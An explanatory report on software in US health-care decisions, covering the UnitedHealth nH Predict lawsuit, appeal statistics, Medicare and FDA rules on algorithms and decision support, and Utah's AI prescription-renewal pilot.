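UnitedHealth describes the process for a patient already in a facility like this:

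1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the report to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home.
2. The coordinator also uses it to help set the dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
3. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators can approve care but can't deny it.
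4. The medical director, a licensed physician, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. Only a medical director can deny coverage.

About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays and another 460 on requests for admission, with about 122 medical directors behind them.

### The two accounts

The plaintiffs say nH Predict overrode the patients' own doctors. A naviHealth spokesperson told BenefitsPRO (2023) that the tool does not make coverage decisions and is "used as a guide".

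| Point in dispute | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| What ends coverage | The predicted date | Medicare's criteria, which a physician applies to each patient |
| Coordinators' freedom | The company disciplines and dismisses those who depart from the prediction | Coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgement |
| Requests for admission | The tool recommends denials | Medical directors never relied on it to deny care, and coordinators stopped using it for these requests in May 2023 |
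| Access to the report | Staff refuse to release it and call it proprietary | The tool gives information to patients, families and facilities |

Neither side's account has been tested at trial. UnitedHealth relies mainly on declarations from two witnesses, and the plaintiffs rely heavily on press reports and on allegations made "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove later.

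Both accounts could also be partly true because of the second step. Suppose two women recover at the same pace, and a strict doctor would send either of them home by day 14. One lives alone, so the tool predicts 21 days for her and 14 for the other. If their coordinators schedule reviews to match the predictions, doctors review one case on day 14 and the other on day 21. Neither doctor looks at the prediction, and both deny further coverage. A physician signed each denial after a proper review, so an auditor who checked only the signatures would miss that the tool's predictions led to one woman getting a week more care than the other.

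Patients can see very little of this. When coverage is about to end, the facility gives the patient a standard notice. UnitedHealth explains in a footnote that she receives a detailed explanation of the decision only if she appeals, whereas an American who is refused a loan can get the reasons without disputing the refusal. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, alleges that after each denial she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and that the company refused to tell her.

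### From the complaint to a broken promise

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from July 1 to July 20 and then told him that more days were "not medically necessary". His physical therapist's notes recorded paralysis and weakness, and the complaint alleges that the company did not review them. His family paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

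His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and more patients joined in 2024. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith, because the court "need only review insurance documents" to resolve them, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The insurer told customers in those documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the plaintiffs may rely only on breaches of the documents' terms.

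This makes the case an unusually direct test of whether a tool or a person decided. UnitedHealth may have broken its promise if the software made the decisions, even where the patient was ready to go home, but it kept the promise if physicians made them, even where they were badly wrong. The ruling also gives patients rather fragile protection, because an insurer could remove the sentence from next year's documents.

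### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with evidence only on whether the tool had replaced its physicians. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to divide the case that way. When the plaintiffs complained that the company was still withholding documents, she ruled on seven categories of them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated March 9.

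| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017; documents discussing nH Predict | Records on rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use the tool | Whether managers told staff to follow the prediction |
| B. Development | Design goals, expected benefits, developers' names | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | Whether naviHealth built the tool to replace doctors' judgement |
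| C. Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on post-acute claims and projected savings | Overall value, revenue and profit | Whether the expected savings depended on shorter stays |
| D. Investigations | Documents on government investigations into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms | What the company told officials about the tool |
| E. Incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees | What happened to staff who departed from the prediction |
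| F. Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing | What the company knew about how staff used the tool |
| G. People | Names and contact details of staff who decided the cases of 300 patients; everyone who trained staff to use the tool | Names for the whole class, which would run into thousands | How staff decided real cases |

The design goals are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a company can design a tool to save money and still use it only as a guide, and staff can treat the output of a harmless planning tool as an order. The review board's papers would show what managers knew, but managers may not have known what happened in day-to-day cases in Wisconsin.

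Category E is probably the most important. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, which draws on an investigation by the news site STAT, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

One percent of a 20-day stay is under five hours, so the target probably applied to averages rather than to single patients. An average target would still put pressure on individual decisions. A coordinator with 40 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, could exceed the 800-day total by only eight days. She could still make an exception for a patient who needed another two weeks, but she would then miss the target unless other patients left a total of six days early. If the records confirm that UnitedHealth enforced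 such a target, the company will find it hard to maintain that the prediction was only a guide for coordinators. It could still argue that its physicians, who made the denials, decided independently.

The 300 cases in category G could help test that argument. Interviewers can ask former medical directors whether they saw the prediction, how long they spent on a file and what happened when they approved more days than the tool expected. The order does not specify how to choose the 300 patients, who could represent the whole class if they were chosen at random but not if either side picked them. UnitedHealth has also agreed to produce data on the number of notices sent to end coverage. Anyone who knows the physicians' total working hours could divide them by that number to find the longest average time they could have spent on each case, which would be telling if it were only a few minutes.

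Without the data and the source code, the plaintiffs can't rerun a prediction. They also can't check whether the six million earlier stays include many that insurers cut short. If they do, the tool may have learned when insurers stop paying as well as when patients recover. The judge was not persuaded that this material is relevant to the contract claims. That is reasonable for those claims, since the question is whether staff deferred to the prediction, which they could do whether or not it was accurate.

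She did allow the plaintiffs to look at the period before July 2019, when naviHealth started managing stays for UnitedHealth. Her order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the change. But the new contractor and the new tool arrived together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Comparing denials before and after May 2023 would be better if UnitedHealth is right that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests then, while naviHealth kept handling those requests. A sharp fall in denials that month would suggest that the tool had been driving them, while no change would support the company.

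### Where the case stands

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected customers. The parties must be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts will not award damages that amount to revising a price filed with a regulator. One of the plaintiffs' claims is that customers overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company knew of this overpayment claim for years and raised its defence far too late. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs could still seek compensation for breach of the plans' terms.

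Patients are dying before the case reaches trial. Frank Perry's estate has taken his place in the lawsuit, and *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asks the court to let William Hull's executors do the same. By 2027 a jury will have to rely on written records for much of what happened in the nursing facilities. Those records already conflict with some memories. Perry's complaint alleges that UnitedHealth denied his admission to a rehabilitation hospital in 2023, but the company points to a record that it granted the request.

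Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

### Is the tool wrong 90 percent of the time?

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict comes from the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which alleges that the tool has a 90 percent error rate and that UnitedHealth keeps using it because only about 0.2 percent of customers appeal.

The 90 percent is the share of appealed denials that the plaintiffs believe reviewers reverse, so it excludes denials that nobody appealed. It also measures the company's denials, not the tool's predictions of how long patients will stay. The 0.2 percent comes from a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different product and mostly cover people under 65.

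KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denied requests for advance approval, and that insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. The inspector general of the US health department looked at admissions to nursing facilities in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients and providers appealed 18 percent of these denials and won 95 percent of the appeals.

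For every 100,000 denials, the three sets of figures give the following:

| Source of the figures | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint | 200 | 180 | 99,800 | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11,500 | 9,281 | 88,500 | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18,000 | 17,100 | 82,000 | 17.1% to 99.1% |

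The last column counts every reversal as a mistaken denial and every failed appeal as a correct one. The lower limit is the error rate if all the denials nobody appealed were right, and the upper limit is the rate if all of them were wrong. The complaint's figures are therefore consistent with almost any true error rate.

The official figures undermine the allegation that hardly anyone appeals, since the actual appeal rate for denied nursing-facility admissions is about 90 times higher than alleged. They also show that insurers reversed at least one in six of these denials, which could not be established from the complaint's figures.

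In general terms, if *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of those that were wrong, and *u* the share of the remaining denials that were wrong, then

*error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u*

The appeals provide *a* and a rough value for *r*, but no information about *u*, which covers most patients. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than *r*, but some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

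Even *r* is uncertain, because an insurer may reverse a denial after the hospital sends a missing document, or may pay a small claim to avoid a dispute. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth deliberately doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge, so that nobody gets far enough to challenge its system in court. If so, those reversals are poor evidence that the original denials were wrong, which weakens the 90 percent figure as evidence.

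The plaintiffs' cases don't fit a 90 percent reversal rate either. Among the first five patients in the amended complaint, three appealed a total of six decisions to end their care, and the independent organisations that review such cases for Medicare ruled in their favour once. People who win their appeals have less reason to sue, so this proves little about patients in general, but it suggests that appeals against the end of a stay may go very differently from appeals against a refused admission.

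The inspector general also found that insurers reversed 97 percent of appealed admission denials by naviHealth, a figure that commentators now cite alongside the lawsuit. It dates from June 2024, a year after coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests, according to UnitedHealth. If the company is right, the 97 percent measures decisions made without the tool. The same caution applies to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, which reports that UnitedHealth denied 71 percent of requests for long-term hospitals, where naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict either. An insurer can evidently deny a great deal of care without it. (AHIP, the insurers' trade body, calls the inspector general's report flawed, according to Connole.)

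### The samples that would settle it

Finding *u* requires examining denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general did something similar in 2022, when its experts reviewed a selection of Medicare Advantage denials and found that 13 percent of refusals to approve care in advance were wrong, according to the physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022). That figure is far below 90 percent, though it covers all kinds of care and an earlier period.

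For nursing-facility admissions, an auditor could draw 400 denials at random from those that patients never appealed. Outside clinicians would review them blind, as suggested for loan files, using only the records as they stood on the day of the denial. If they found 120 wrong, *u* would be 30 percent, give or take about 4.5 points. Adding the appealed denials, and counting every reversal as an error, would give an overall error rate of 0.18 × 95 + 0.82 × 30, or about 42 percent. Decisions to end a stay, which matter most in the lawsuit, would need a separate sample.

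This would show how often the denials were wrong but not whether the tool made them. For that, an auditor needs the predicted length of each stay, the review dates, the last day of coverage and the patient's condition on that day. UnitedHealth agreed to produce a template of the nH Predict report, but the auditor would need the completed reports. The auditor has to compare patients in similar condition who received different predictions. If those with shorter predictions lost coverage sooner, the tool was affecting the decision. Showing that coverage often ended on the predicted date wouldn't be enough, because a good model would often predict the date on which a patient recovers.

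An experiment would give even clearer evidence. For a few months, and at little cost, naviHealth could hide the report from the coordinators of a random half of new patients, then compare how many patients in each half were denied further care and when. Finding no difference would be much better evidence for its account than a declaration.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Sometimes a simple record, such as the time spent on each decision, is enough for an audit. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compares the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the two are not an accepted pair, the system prepares a denial for a doctor to sign. Doctors could sign these in batches, and over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

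Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not artificial intelligence, and that it speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California.

Cigna's description of the software may well be right, but it does little to show who decided the claims. If mismatched codes are enough to deny a claim, the doctor's signature is a formality. If the claim needs a medical judgement, nobody can make one in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's reply about timing is stronger, because a patient who has already had her test is better off than one sent home unable to walk, although she may have to pay for the test.

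UnitedHealth describes a much fuller review, so a record of how long each review took may not resolve its case. A medical director could spend half an hour on a file, but the tool could still have suggested the date it reached her.

### What Medicare and California require

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. These rules apply whether or not the insurer uses software.

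The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained in a February 2024 memo how its coverage rules apply to algorithms. It gave an example that closely resembles the lawsuit. An insurer may use software to predict the length of a patient's stay, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and establish that she no longer qualifies.

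The process UnitedHealth describes appears to satisfy this rule, because a physician reassesses each patient before a denial. But the rule doesn't cover the choice of the review date. It also doesn't require insurers to keep the prediction with the decision, and an inspector would need that record to find out whether the prediction led to the decision.

California went further with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. It prohibits health insurers from basing a decision solely on data about a group of patients, and allows only physicians and other qualified professionals to deny care on medical grounds. Software must not replace their decision-making, and state regulators can inspect it. The Lokken plaintiffs want similar rules, but the law would probably not help the Californians among them, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Judge Tunheim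 dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims for the same reason.

Federal regulators mainly see totals. Insurers have to publish figures on their requests, denials and appeals, but for Medicare Advantage these largely repeat what the insurers already reported, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. If the data also included any software used, with its version and output, CMS could compare tools without waiting for a court to order disclosure.

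### WISeR, Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has mostly paid for care without requiring approval in advance. In January 2026 CMS began to change that with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it.

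CMS pays these companies a share of the money their refusals save, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a more direct financial interest in refusals than naviHealth's coordinators had under the alleged target. The clinicians who are supposed to act as a check also work for these companies.

The pilot's denial rate will be a poor guide to whether the software is too strict. KFF found that traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent of the few requests it handled in 2024, while Becker's *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* reports 7.7 percent for the private plans. Traditional Medicare requires approval only where it already suspects a problem, so we would expect a high denial rate with or without AI. Appeals data will be incomplete, as in the nH Predict case, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. CMS could fill that gap by having outside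 clinicians review a random sample of each company's denials, and it could reduce the company's payment for each one they find wrong.

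## Clinical decision support: where the US regulator draws the line

Insurers use software to decide which care to pay for, and doctors use it to decide which care to give. Whether a person or the software really decides has different legal consequences in the two cases. If a program only supports a doctor's judgement, its developer may be able to sell it in the United States without first showing a regulator that its advice is good.

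The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices in the US. Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption.

### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four criteria to escape device regulation. The law firms' notes Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the wording, which comes to this:

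1. **No images or signals.** The software isn't meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A program that reads X-rays is therefore a device, however well it explains itself.
2. **Medical information.** Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as a treatment guideline.
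3. **Advice to a professional.** Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. An app that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.
4. **Independent review.** Its purpose is to let the professional review for herself the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody intends her to "rely primarily" on it when she makes a decision about an individual patient.

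Developers can still sell software that fails a criterion, but it counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval first. The FDA chooses not to enforce these requirements for some kinds of software it considers low-risk.

The criterion on independent review depends on the software's intended use, not on how doctors use it in practice. In the SCHUFA case, a score counted as a decision because the lender drew strongly on it. As the Cures Act is worded, however, an exempt program does not become a device even if a hospital's doctors accept every recommendation within five seconds. An auditor who learns that a program is exempt therefore knows how its developer meant doctors to use it, but still has to find out how they actually use it.

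### What the doctor needs to see

Suppose a program recommends a reduced dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for a woman with an irregular heartbeat. Under the usual US dosing rule, a patient with this condition takes half the normal dose if she meets at least two of three criteria: she is 80 or older, she weighs 60 kilograms or less, or her creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) is 1.5 or more. The program shows the rule and the patient's age (81), weight (58 kilograms) and creatinine (1.1). Her doctor can check all of this in a minute. If the patient obviously weighs more than 60 kilograms, the doctor can see that the recommendation is wrong and why.

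The FDA recommends that exempt software show several kinds of information in plain language. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post on the new guidance, and the digital medicine society DiMe give broadly the same list:

| What the software should show | For the apixaban recommendation | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patients | For doctors treating adults with this heart condition | Whether the tool is meant for this patient |
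| Inputs | Age, weight and creatinine | Whether the figures are correct and recent |
| Sources and logic | The dosing rule and where it comes from | Whether the rule leads to this dose |
| Development and validation | Who tested the tool, on which patients, with what results | How often it errs |
| Missing data and known limits | No weight on file since 2023 | Whether the advice rests on a gap |

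The list covers what the doctor should be able to see when she decides, but it doesn't include keeping a copy of that information. If the patient has a serious bleed a year later, an investigator may be unable to tell which weight the program used.

### The January 2026 revision

The FDA first published its full interpretation of the four criteria in September 2022. It replaced that version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new one on 29 January.

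In 2022 the FDA took a strict view of what counts as supporting a professional. Software failed the criterion on advice if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or if it dealt with a time-critical decision, a term the guidance did not define further, according to the National Law Review. The FDA was concerned about automation bias. It thought people were more likely to accept a single answer than to pick uncritically from a list, and more likely to accept it when they had no time to consider anything else, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

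The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation in some cases, mainly where only one option is clinically appropriate. This change is sensible because the apixaban rule, for example, leads to one standard dose, and adding a wrong dose to the screen to give the doctor a choice would make the program worse. In other situations, software that issues a single definitive diagnosis or instruction still generally counts as a device.

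Urgency is now considered under the criterion on independent review. Time-critical software still generally fails, as the training provider CITI Program explains, so the practical result is often the same. The new reason fits better because an urgent recommendation is still advice, but a doctor with thirty seconds can't review its basis.

Cooley notes that the FDA now considers automation bias as part of independent review too, and criticises the agency for offering little evidence that the bias exists. That is a fair criticism of the guidance, but better evidence is available, including trials in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice.

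It is less clear how much the revision reduces what the FDA asks developers to disclose. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said it would "cut unnecessary regulation", and some commentators read it as asking for less disclosure. But Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the agency now expects clear, accessible documentation, and the recommended items still include validation and known limits. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) points out that none of this is binding on developers. Covington doesn't regard the revision as a fundamental shift.

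In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. They also observe that the document Makary presented as a boost for artificial intelligence doesn't specifically mention AI.

### Three of the FDA's examples

The guidance contains dozens of examples. Three of the kinds that DocNotes lists show where the line falls.

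A program that checks for drug interactions is exempt. For example, when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the program might warn that combining it with the patient's cholesterol drug is dangerous. The exemption is hard to object to because the doctor can look up the interaction in the reference the program cites and choose another antibiotic.

**A long-term risk calculator.** The program estimates that a man of 55 has a 12 percent chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, which might justify a daily pill. His doctor has weeks to consider the estimate and discuss it with him. This program can also be exempt. The doctor can see what produced the 12 percent if the calculator uses a published formula with eight inputs, but she may be unable to review the basis for a machine-learning model with 200 inputs, even with that much time.

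Software that warns a nurse that a patient will probably develop a life-threatening infection within hours generally remains a medical device. This would be true even if its formula were as simple as the apixaban rule, because the nurse has to act before she can check it. Treating the software as a device makes sense because the FDA can examine it in advance, while the nurse has no chance to.

The third example also shows a weakness in the test. The test depends on whether the medical situation leaves enough time for a review, but a heavy workload can leave too little time whatever the medical situation. A doctor with 40 risk estimates to review in a morning is in much the same position as the nurse, yet the doctor's software stays exempt.

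### Can a doctor review a machine-learning output?

One objection to the fourth criterion is that no doctor can independently review the basis of a prediction from a large machine-learning model. She can read all 200 inputs but can't work out how the model combined them. Such software could therefore never be exempt under a strict reading of the criterion. A looser reading would let a developer meet it by displaying information that no doctor can use to check the prediction.

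Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Good validation evidence for a model might likewise take the place of a visible chain of reasoning. A doctor who knows how often the model was right, and in which patients, has some basis for deciding how far to trust it.

How far this helps depends on the patients. Suppose a study finds that a tool flags 90 percent of people who have a condition and wrongly flags 10 percent of people who don't. If *s* is the share of sick patients it flags, *f* the share of healthy patients it flags, and *p* the share of all patients who are sick, then

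*share of alerts that are right = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]*

In a specialist hospital where 20 percent of patients have the condition, 69 percent of the alerts are right. In a general clinic where 2 percent have it, only 16 percent are, although the tool and its test results are the same. A doctor at the clinic who reads "90 percent" on the screen as the chance that her patient is ill will greatly overestimate that chance. She needs to know which patients the developer tested the tool on, and how common the condition is among her own patients.

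Even then, the statute refers to a decision about "an individual patient", and a model with excellent average performance could still have used another patient's blood test. The clinician would have to notice that from the inputs or from her own examination. An explanation of the model's reasoning would not reliably help her catch the error either, as the trial with marked X-rays showed.

The argument that validation can replace visible reasoning is more persuasive for software that the FDA regulates, because the agency can examine the validation evidence. For exempt software, the doctor may have to rely on the developer's own account of its tests. It seems odd to accept validation as a substitute most readily where no regulator has examined the evidence.

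### Source attributes in patient records

A separate federal rule makes some developers disclose this kind of evidence. ONC, the health department's office for health technology, revised its standards for certifying electronic patient-record systems (ONC, 2024). A developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified system must now provide details of the tool, known as *source attributes* or an AI "model card" (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). These details are meant to show hospitals how the developer built, trained and validated the tool.

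The rule applies to certified systems, which more than 96 percent of US hospitals and 78 percent of office-based doctors use, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. However, Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC did not adopt a proposed requirement to indicate clearly when another company's source attributes are unavailable. A doctor who finds no information about a tool may therefore not know whether anyone ever supplied it.

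In December 2025 the government proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove this requirement. The rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and change seven. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the source attributes would end on the day the final rule is published, and the criterion for audit reports is also among those proposed for removal. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) gave the public until 27 February 2026 to comment. In late August 2026 ASTP/ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal, so the requirement was still in force. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised developers in the spring not to remove anything early.

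Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports the agency's argument that nobody has demonstrated the clinical usefulness of model cards and that removing them fits the White House's deregulation policy. Hospitals need the information in the cards when they choose a tool, and investigators need it when a patient is harmed. Neither use would show up as better care at the bedside, and it may well be true that few doctors read the cards during a consultation. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls the requirements narrow but counts them among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care. Without them, hospitals would depend largely on the FDA's non-binding recommendations and on their contracts.

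### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In Utah, software may do more than advise a doctor. A 2024 state law allows officials to suspend specific rules for companies that want to test AI, and in October 2025 they signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, all parties signed it. The agreement was for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

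The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
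3. It asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. If they don't, it refers her to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer a renewal back to one.

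The original drug list has 192 entries. Many are as harmless as vitamin D, but the list also includes antidepressants, apixaban and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that pain drugs were excluded, but ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list. Utah has since shortened the list by one drug, according to the State of Utah's slides *Healthcare AI*, or by two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

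Renewing a prescription can require a new decision about the dose. Suppose a woman who weighs 58 kilograms turned 80 last month. She now meets two of the three conditions for a lower dose of apixaban, so her current dose is too high. The renewal software can't change the dose and should refer her to a doctor, but it will do so only if it has her weight on record. In May 2026, Utah considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and the state's slides list better record access among the improvements to the pilot.

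### How many renewals a doctor checks

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Becker's Hospital Review reported a limit of 250 prescriptions per drug class for the initial checks, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients. In IOSCO's terms, a person is in the loop in phase one. From phase two onwards the software decides alone, because a doctor can only try to correct a mistake after the pharmacy has the prescription.

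Phase three would detect a widespread fault but could easily miss a rare one. Suppose the software handles 2,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous. With a random sample of 5 percent, the reviewers have about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the ten. With a 10 percent sample, the chance is still about 35 percent.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report that includes the number of requests the software accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, how often the doctor agreed, complaints, and a random selection of anonymised extracts. The company must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of. It may not learn of every case, because a patient who is admitted to hospital may never tell the company that renewed her pills.

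### What the doctors found

After five months, the state published results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. For every 1,000 requests they come to roughly this:

| | Software recommended renewal | Software referred the case to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed | 655 | 193 |
| Doctor disagreed | 65 (wanted more information, such as a laboratory result) | 87 (thought the referral too cautious) |

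The 87 took up some time but put nobody at risk. The 65 matter more, since from phase two onwards such renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had asked for the missing test. Most might still do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". In the same update, the office said that an outside security test had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

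A clean safety record in phase one is weak evidence that the software is safe on its own, because a doctor approved every renewal. Phase two would be a better but still limited test. If 1,000 unchecked renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

The 91 percent agreement on renewals is also lower than the 99.2 percent Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. That figure comes from a study that compared the AI's treatment plans with doctors' plans in 500 urgent-care cases, a different task from renewals. The company's founders co-wrote the study.

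Agreement may overstate the software's accuracy too. The doctors judged each case on information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new medicine, they might not have known to ask either. They were also reviewing a recommendation the software had already made, which risks automation bias. The State of Utah says in its slides that the reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors, but two doctors can miss the same thing. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could be more conclusive if its doctors interviewed a sample of patients themselves without seeing the software's answers.

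### What an investigator could obtain

Doctronic promised to log "every decision point" and make the log available for review, which is more than Regulation B requires of a lender. But the agreement doesn't mention the software version or set a period for keeping the log, so it may be impossible to replay a decision a year later, particularly since Doctronic plans to keep updating the system.

The name on a prescription could also mislead an investigator. Utah agreed not to take action against doctors whose only role is as "the named prescriber" for renewals they had no direct part in. In phase three, most prescriptions could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case. The pharmacist would know from the label that software made the decision, but someone who had only the doctor's name would not.

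A patient has less information than the state for reviewing a decision. She learns at the start that she is dealing with AI and where she can complain. But the agreement exempts the software from the requirement in Utah's telehealth law to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It doesn't waive any privacy laws, so she may still have a right to her data under those. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, also found the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability if a wrong renewal injures someone. The state's slides mention new terms to clarify liability.

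The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused a day later, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This was a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the later phases, which were the point of the pilot.

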